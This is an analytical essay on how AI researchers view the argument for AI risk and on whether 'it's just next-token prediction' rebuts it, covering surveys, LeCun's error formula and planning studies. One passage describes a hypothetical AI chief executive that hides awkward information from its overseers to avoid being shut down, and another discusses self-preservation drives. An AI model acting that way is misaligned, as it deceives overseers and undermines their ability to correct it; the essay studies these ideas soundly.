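Someone can know a technology very well without knowing a particular argument about it. What Brooks and LeCun wrote about the risk argument shows how well they knew it, but most AI researchers have never written about it, so finding out what they know takes surveys or interviews. Many surveys have asked AI researchers when advanced AI will arrive, but far fewer have asked what they know about the case for worrying. One early poll that didn't ask this became a well-known rebuttal to that case.

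### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he blamed for many of the alarming headlines of the time. Etzioni objected that Bostrom was a philosopher and that quantifying risks is a job for actuaries, a standard that would also disqualify AI researchers. He still asked leading AI researchers for their opinion, because he thought Bostrom had relied on weak surveys, including one of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

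He chose the Fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, which gives the title for major contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. In March 2016 the society sent 193 of them a single question on his behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied (41%), and they answered:

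- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that for 92.5% of the Fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so on Etzioni's reading he didn't believe superintelligent AI was a threat. Dafoe and Russell said the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also asked whether we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change because they are decades away.

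They were right. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" did deny P1, though the multiple-choice poll didn't record their reasons. The other 60 accepted that superintelligence would come and disagreed only about when, which the risk argument doesn't specify. Etzioni's article was milder than its title, since it listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the "valid concerns about AI". He also had a technical reason to doubt that superintelligence was close, because the best programs still couldn't score above 60% on eighth-grade science tests. In 2016 that was decent evidence about the next few years, and it didn't depend on the poll.

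Dafoe and Russell pointed to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The question was at least about harm, but the figure combines mildly bad outcomes with catastrophes, so it doesn't show that most respondents saw a serious chance of catastrophe.

They also told the story of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind reactors and atomic bombs. The story is a good answer to anyone who says "never" because a great expert said so. But it is only one case, picked because the expert was wrong, and doesn't tell us how often experts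 are wrong. It also weakens the case for relying on the figure from Bostrom's survey, because if Rutherford's eminence didn't make him reliable about the future of physics, being highly cited doesn't make AI researchers reliable about the future of AI.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said that scientists should use data to assess the risk, and that his article had offered unique data. He didn't explain how data about timing could show that experts saw no threat.

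### Gates puts the argument to 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 were picked at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the other five came from recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released eleven of the conversations, Gates describes paid Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes with people who had answered a cold email.

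The email didn't mention AI safety, so the topic can't have attracted or put off many people at that stage. But very few replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

Gates gave each researcher an example in which someone tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and not run out of money. Such wishes are hard to turn into a formula that a machine can optimise, so the AI may pursue something slightly different. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. That argument is close to P2.

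Gates next asked about P3. In the scenario, the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people must approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out awkward information. The question was whether such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid being shut down or limited.

The researchers split on both questions. Of the 95 who answered the first, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Of the 91 who answered the shutdown question, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 said both. Many seem to have been working out their views as they spoke.

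Their commonest objections to the first argument were that:

- the normal course of AI development would solve the problem
- people have badly aligned goals too
- developers would test systems and catch problems before release
- nobody would design the objective that way
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect

The researchers most often replied to the shutdown argument that designers would choose a better objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. These are roughly LeCun's answers to Russell in 2019, and most of them engage the risk argument by denying P2 or P4. A researcher who had read nothing about AI risk could think of these answers within minutes.

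Many of the interviewees probably did just that. About three-quarters had heard of "AI safety", but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment", the usual name for the problem behind P2. Yet 30 of the 55 people who called the P2 argument valid had never heard of alignment. Those who knew the term were only somewhat more likely to call the argument valid (just under two-thirds did, compared with a little over half of those who didn't know it).

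The interviews also give little support to the idea that better researchers reject the argument. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have higher h-indices, which measure how many papers someone has published and how often others cite them. The analysis compared many pairs of variables, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody checked it comprehensively.

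Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed it. Five or six months later, 82 people answered a follow-up email. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new in their work because of it. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. People who had never called the P2 argument valid were more likely to report a lasting effect. They may have come to accept the argument or thought of better objections.

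### Field's survey of familiarity

Severin Field used Gates's interviews to design a survey, described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10%) replied. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding his work.

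Field asked people to rate how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The possible answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The safety concepts included instrumental convergence, the claim behind P3; scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people; and coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

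| Safety concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field reports the figures in the outer columns, and the middle column is the remainder. His abstract understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is higher because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

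Even by the correct figure, most of these experts could not have explained the term "instrumental convergence". Among academics alone, 70% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. This is good evidence that AI experts don't automatically know the literature on AI risk, but weaker evidence that they don't know the idea itself.

In the machine-learning half of the survey, about 43% of the experts had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Pre-training does this when it lowers a language model's loss. It's hard to believe that so many people who work in machine learning don't know this, so some must know the practice but not its textbook name. Similarly, 51% of Field's experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although only 21%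 knew the technical term well.

### What the experts believed

Field used the language model Claude to help take nine statements from the objections and replies in 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. The experts rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) was defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns show average ratings before the experts did any reading.

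| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
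| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible, because someone can think a 5% chance of catastrophe deserves a lot of research and also think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

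Field concludes that the experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that their answers were correlated. For example, those who expected AI to have no goals of its own also tended to think we could always turn it off. But answers would also be correlated if most experts were spread out between the two extremes, so the correlations don't show that there are two camps.

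### Were the sceptics just unfamiliar with it?

The experts who knew the safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

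These are modest effects in a small survey. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity is associated with about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The 21% group was about 23 of the 111 people, and the 29% of them who thought future AIs would be goalless tools were about seven people. At the other group's rate there would have been nine or ten, and a difference of two or three people could easily be chance.

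Safety researchers also complicate the comparison. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work, and most presumably chose that work because they were worried. They made up 9% of the sample, which is at most about ten people, and the averages in the table are consistent with only seven. Averages from so few people are unreliable, but safety researchers could still make up a large part of a group of 23.

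Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises. This is possible, but people who are already worried have more reason than sceptics to read about AI risk. Unfamiliarity and scepticism could also both follow from a belief about the technology. The safety researchers were much more inclined than the academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI. A researcher who thinks current methods are a dead end may reasonably see no hurry and may never look up the literature. Defining instrumental convergence for that researcher wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about P1.

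Field did run an experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. Each participant read a short passage chosen at random, then rated the nine statements again. The passages came from:

- Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
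- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing and moved slightly towards concern overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any passage. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, you might expect a clear explanation from Russell to make a visible difference. But the test was weak, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, roughly 22 for each passage, and Field had told them the reading would take less than five minutes. Gates's interviewees had up to an hour to raise objections in conversation, and half reported a lasting effect, but Gates had no comparison group who talked about something else.

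Self-selection makes these results harder to interpret. About nine out of ten people did not answer Field's email, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the share of all researchers who know instrumental convergence would be lower than 21%.

People who worry about AI risk should be careful about using these results to dismiss researchers' objections. "You haven't read the literature" is also an appeal to standing, and it answers an objection no better than "you've never built anything" does. For example, a researcher who tells Gates that developers will test systems before release has denied P4. Someone still has to explain why the tests might fail, even if the researcher has never heard of scalable oversight.

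Field's survey also gives a little support to the complaint that people who worry about AI know less about the technical side. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts than the other experts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on their neighbours. But this finding again rests on fewer than a dozen people, and you can understand how a language model works without knowing much about Markov random fields. Field did not ask about next-token prediction or post-training, which would be a fairer test of the complaint today.

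### Newer surveys

Field's participants rated their own knowledge. In late 2024, the *LessWrong* writer leogao tested attendees' knowledge more directly, though less formally, at the NeurIPS conference. leogao reports in *My hobby* that 24 of 38 people stopped at random in the conference hall could say what the letters AGI stand for. Some readers found this hard to believe, and one said he would probably have answered no just to hear what came next. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that many people at a leading AI conference don't follow the debate about advanced AI at all.

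*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did measure familiarity, but among the audience at a Harvard book talk rather than AI researchers. It compared 89 people's answers before and after the talk, which took place in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among people with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. This is consistent with the argument persuading people who are new to it. But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, and a talk can persuade newcomers even if its argument is unsound.

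The large surveys of AI researchers have mostly measured opinion rather than familiarity with the argument. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. By Field's account, roughly 40% of the respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She is right, but van Erven's complaint identifies a real weakness, because people can give a probability without knowing any argument for or against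 it.

Digital Journal reported another survey in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a marked change from the tone of Etzioni's article. The result makes it harder to claim that only outsiders worry, but it doesn't show which premises the researchers accept.

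The survey people have used most like Etzioni's comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and classified 3.4% of the answers as existential risk. Ananya Karanam, one of the team, had already presented this result in a post called *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

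The survey asked for each researcher's greatest worry, so the answers don't show how many were worried about existential risk at all. Only 7.1% named jobs, for example, but that doesn't mean the other 93% don't care about unemployment. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control had a separate category with 4.0%, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. The five categories add up to 12%, although some answers may count more than once. Even so, nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which supports the team's broader finding that in 2024 more researchers worried most about what people would do with AI than about AI escaping control.

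O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask whether the researchers knew the risk argument, but they found that more researchers named public misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4%) than named existential risk. An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), noted that researchers tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, attributing public concerns to a lack of knowledge. One respondent was most worried that people couldn't recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods".

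## What "it's just next-token prediction" claims

The survey respondent who thought current AI was only a fancy description of statistical methods was making a common complaint. Its most popular form is "it's just next-token prediction", which people use against all sorts of claims about AI, including the risk argument. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reject the phrase in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, but they write that if everyone were convinced of it, it would be hard to see why language models might pose an existential threat.

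That depends on what "just" is supposed to rule out. The phrase can mean at least four things, and only two of them would trouble the risk argument:

| What the speaker may mean | Premise it would deny, if true |
|---|---|
| Training: developers trained the model to predict text | None |
| Ability: a text predictor can never plan or reason better than people | P1, for language models |
| Goals: a text predictor doesn't aim at anything | P2 and P3 |
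| Understanding: the model doesn't know what its words mean, or isn't conscious | None |

None of the four premises is about how the system was trained. Describing the training therefore doesn't rebut them unless someone also explains why a system trained that way must stay weak or aimless. Consciousness is irrelevant too, as Russell's example of the program with a plan to destroy humanity shows. But "understanding" is ambiguous. If it means the ability to use information correctly in new situations, a system without it would plan badly, so saying that a model lacks understanding is a claim about its ability.

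The claims about ability and goals are relevant to the risk argument if they are backed by a reason. If language models can never out-plan people, P1 can only come true through some other kind of AI. If they can't have goals, they can't have the wrong ones, and they have no reason to avoid being switched off.

A true statement about how a model was trained can lead listeners to a doubtful conclusion about what it can do. Kelsey Piper, who wrote The Argument's column on Tyler Austin Harper, calls this "highbrow misinformation". The term comes from Joseph Heath, who used it for claims about climate change that are rarely technically false but still mislead well-informed people.

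### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) coined the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model can't do something from a description of how it works, without showing why one follows from the other. Critics commit it when they say that a model can't reason because it only does statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, Millière and Buckner point out, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

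There is also no obvious reason to stop at tokens when describing a language model. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why people who want to be hard-nosed don't say that the model only crunches numbers, since that is what the computer is doing. Few people are tempted to say this, perhaps because it would apply equally to a spreadsheet and a flight simulator.

The inference works if someone adds the missing step, which is that a language model can only look up stored answers. Such a model would fail on problems nobody had solved before, and that would be a good reason to doubt P1. Millière and Buckner discuss a machine like this, now usually called Blockhead, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. A large team has stored a good reply to everything anyone might say to it, so it converses like a person by looking up replies. They note that some of GPT-4's successes could have a similar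 explanation, because its training data probably included the answers to many of the exams it was given. But whether a model can do more than look up answers depends on what it has learned, and Millière and Buckner argue that finding out requires testing the trained model and looking inside it, not just considering its training objective.

Accusing someone of the fallacy doesn't show that language models can reason, either. A doorbell can't play Chopin, even though it makes sound the way a piano does, with a hammer striking metal.

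### Shanahan's version

Some people use the phrase without committing the fallacy. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which takes in text and gives probabilities for the next token, from the larger system around it, such as a chatbot. He says that when you give the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", you have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. The same model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where there is hardly any fact to know.

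Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that a language model does next-token prediction. But he finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen, even if unreliably. So he accepts the description without inferring that the model can't do much.

Philosophers took Shanahan to be saying that chatbots are nothing more than predictors. He denies this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), and says it would have been better to write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction than "reduced to" it. His subject is when we should use words like "belief". He thinks such words apply most naturally to creatures that can, for example, go and check whether a pot is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. He sees less need for caution about using them as developers give a model images, web pages, the ability to run code, or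 a robot's body. These are points about how to describe AI systems, and the risk argument doesn't claim that they have beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues, who were among the philosophers he was answering, argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. Grzankowski and colleagues say WD-40's function is still to displace water, as its makers intended. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers don't seem to have changed the formula to improve it for that use. In their view, language models are like Play-Doh, because post-training reshapes them to answer questions and give advice.

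They also argue that the phrase explains very little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and a model trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the second can tell you how to whisk an egg. To explain that, you have to describe what each has learned.

The argument about explanation is more useful here than the one about function, because a thing can do more than its official function. WD-40 frees rusty bolts whether or not that is its function, and a model that planned better than people would satisfy P1 even if its function were still to predict text.

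A thought experiment in Shanahan's 2022 paper counts against inferring what a model can't do from how it was trained. In it, a network that starts out producing random tokens is trained only on human ratings, with an astronomical number of raters and as much time as they need. Shanahan thinks the network would eventually match a model trained in the usual way, and he concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than how it was made.

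### Piper's base model

Piper argues that the phrase doesn't even accurately describe the assistants people use. In one test, Piper asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter. It treated the instruction as part of the text and continued with a story about a Mrs Taylor, her sons and an old letter. Given the same request, a modern assistant wrote a mediocre poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour we see in AI.

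This comparison changes both training and size, because GPT-2 is a base model but is also tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges. Shanahan's 2022 paper explains how to get answers from a base model without further training. You introduce the question as part of a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, and include a couple of sample answers, so that the most likely continuation is another answer. A strong base model can therefore do some of what Piper credits to post-training, though less reliably.

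Piper also notes that an assistant can write deliberately surprising text on request. Even a system that picks likely words would do this if it predicted well, because a request for a surprising sentence is usually followed by one.

One of Piper's readers replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, because later training only shifts the probabilities and nearly all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right that an assistant still produces a probability for each possible next token. But a prediction is an estimate of something, and after post-training the probability an assistant gives "Hayes" no longer estimates whether that word comes next in any existing text. The less dismissive term "next-token generator" would describe every stage accurately.

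### Alexander's comparison with the brain

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, was partly a response to such comments. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Evolution shaped people by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the model, but the model needn't work by consulting a list of which tokens often follow which. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude places line breaks in text, which found that the process involves surprisingly elaborate geometry.

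Alexander then compares AI to the brain, using a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. If you meet a tiger, you use what you know about tigers, such as that they pounce, to predict what you are about to see and feel. He says that people are next-sense-datum predictors at the same level that AI is a next-token predictor, and that both are doing something else at other levels.

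Predictive coding is an influential theory rather than an established account of everything the brain does, and Alexander himself calls the analogy very close but "not exact". The best objection is that a base model can't run an experiment to find out which of two explanations is correct. A child who wonders whether the pot is full can look inside or tip it over, while a base model learns from a fixed collection of text, and its predictions don't change what it sees next. It can learn a great deal about pots this way, but only what people thought to write down.

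Yann LeCun has tried to measure the difference. In LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, he assumes that a child's optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun puts the text used to train a language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about 50 times as much data. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one moment of a child's view is usually much like the last, while text is compact. But most of what the child sees never appears in writing. In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, which The Decoder reported, LeCun again argued that predicting tokens can't capture the continuous physical world.

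This is a fair objection to treating a base model as a kind of brain, and it gives a reason to expect gaps in what the model learns, especially about physical things. It doesn't make the inference Alexander was attacking valid, because a system with gaps in its knowledge may still do real reasoning about what it does know. The objection also applies less to an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. A second weakness in the comparison matters more to the risk argument. People also have hunger, pain and ambition, so our resemblance to predictors is little evidence about whether a predictor would have goals.

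### LeCun's formula

LeCun's slides also contain the best-known technical argument that generating one token at a time limits what a model can do. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. The answer survives its first token with probability 1 − e. If the next token carries the same risk, whatever came before, it survives two tokens with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and n tokens with probability

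P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Take an error rate of one token in a thousand and an answer of 10,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of a long magazine article:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

So the model would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra in LeCun's argument is correct. Miranda (2026) lists its assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error probability e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun states the independence assumption himself on a slide for a New York University seminar.

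The assumption about recovery makes an enormous difference. Suppose the model, or software checking its work, repairs 99% of the errors. The chance that a token causes a lasting error then falls from 0.001 to 0.00001:

0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90

In a *LessWrong* discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one reply pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer and then correct its own mistake. The probability of a wrong final answer then rises and falls again, which is impossible under LeCun's formula.

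Software can also correct a model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for each step several times, until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If an answer needs a lead of four votes, the mistake wins about once in 96 million steps, so the chance of a million correct steps in a row is about 0.99. Without voting, that chance is practically zero. To keep the same chance of success on longer tasks, the lead has to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. But voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, so it won't correct a fact the model usually gets wrong.

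Even without repairs, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a correct answer can be. The length at which the chance of success drops to one half is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), which gives:

- e = 0.01: about 69 tokens
- e = 0.001: about 693 tokens

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to argue for optimism, because small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. If a model makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can finish tasks roughly ten times as long.

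Tokens also differ in how risky they are. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) collect studies suggesting that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the others become easier to predict as the text goes on. If only 5% of the 10,000 tokens could ruin the answer, and each still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance of success would be 0.999^500, or about 0.61. This estimate is generous, because the model is more likely to get the tokens that matter wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis, and nobody has fitted it to a single set of measurements.

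### Do errors really build up?

LeCun's supporters have a stronger version of the argument. A comment quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* says that a model predicts well because its input resembles the human writing it learned from. Each token it generates makes that input slightly less like human writing, so its later predictions should get worse.

Sinha and colleagues found something like this when they gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as they received one word after another. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test, answering without writing out any reasoning, got fewer than half its runs right by the fifteenth turn.

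They then edited the record of earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more mistakes they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. They suggest that this comes from training on prediction, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. This happened in larger models too. According to *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), errors are also related because a faulty calculation about an early token affects everything the model produces afterwards.

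So errors aren't independent. A tendency to copy earlier mistakes doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because the first mistake happens before there is anything to copy. But it does make recovery harder, which weakens the case against LeCun's formula because that case relies on recovery.

Data from longer tasks gave the formula some support at first. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that agents' success rate on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, fell roughly exponentially with the time a person would need. On that pattern, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took this as a sign that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. He later changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during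 a task.

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't establish that either. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. Overall, it survives the first hour 60% of the time and both hours 45% of the time. Its failure rate seems to drop from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, though it never changed within any task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of this drop in accuracy came from the longer lists included with the longer tasks. The result counts against a constant e, but the error rate was higher on longer tasks, which doesn't help LeCun's critics.

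LeCun's argument addresses P1, because if it were sound, language models could never carry out long plans. He isn't sceptical of P1 in general, since the same slides repeat his view that machines will eventually surpass people. The slides also describe language models as "not controllable". If he is right about that but wrong about their limits, P4 is more likely.

### A task that next-token training fails to teach

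People who believe in AI risk often reply that predicting text well requires understanding what the text is about. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. It argues that an AI that could predict the professor's answer would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is persuasive about an AI that makes such predictions successfully, but it doesn't show that training on prediction will produce one.

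*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task that models fail to learn when trained in the standard way to predict the next token. The task amounts to finding a route on a map where several separate roads lead out from a central town, each passing through a few villages. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, along with the names of the central town and the village at the end of one road, and has to list the places on the way to that village. This is easy if you start at the destination and work backwards, because only one road leads to it.

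During ordinary training, the model sees the correct route so far and predicts the next village. Once it knows the first village, it can find each later one by looking for the connection that starts at the village before it, without considering the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The cheat gives the model every village except the first, which is the only one that requires a real choice. Once the model has mastered the cheat, predicting the rest of the route no longer helps it learn how to make that choice.

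The researchers trained several models on 200,000 such maps, including two kinds of neural network and a version of GPT-2 already trained on English text. The models reproduced the training routes perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they chose the first village at random, so with five roads they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers started a model down a wrong road, it almost always followed the road to the end.

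These models never learned the hardest step, and they went wrong at the start. LeCun's formula describes a different failure. He assumes that a model has learned to make each step well but slips while producing a long answer.

Two changes to the training show why the models fail. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the route backwards, from the destination to the centre, even models trained from scratch could solve the task while still predicting one token at a time. In the other change, the researchers replaced the correct route with meaningless tokens during training, so the model had to work out every village from the map alone. Most maps were too hard for the models to learn this way, but they solved the task on some of the easier ones. So these networks can represent the solution, and generating one token at a time doesn't prevent them from producing it. The failure comes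 from training a model to continue a correct answer in an order where the difficult choice comes first.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem, because a writer may have to settle the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page. They didn't test this. If the problem is widespread, it is a good reason to doubt that pre-training alone produces strong planners, but P1 doesn't require pre-training to do it alone. Their claim that no checking software could recover a plan the model never learned is too strong for the toy task, because a program could keep requesting routes until one ends in the right village. With five roads, ten random attempts would include the right one about 89% of the time. Guessing would be impractical with millions of roads.

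### What rewards for checked results change

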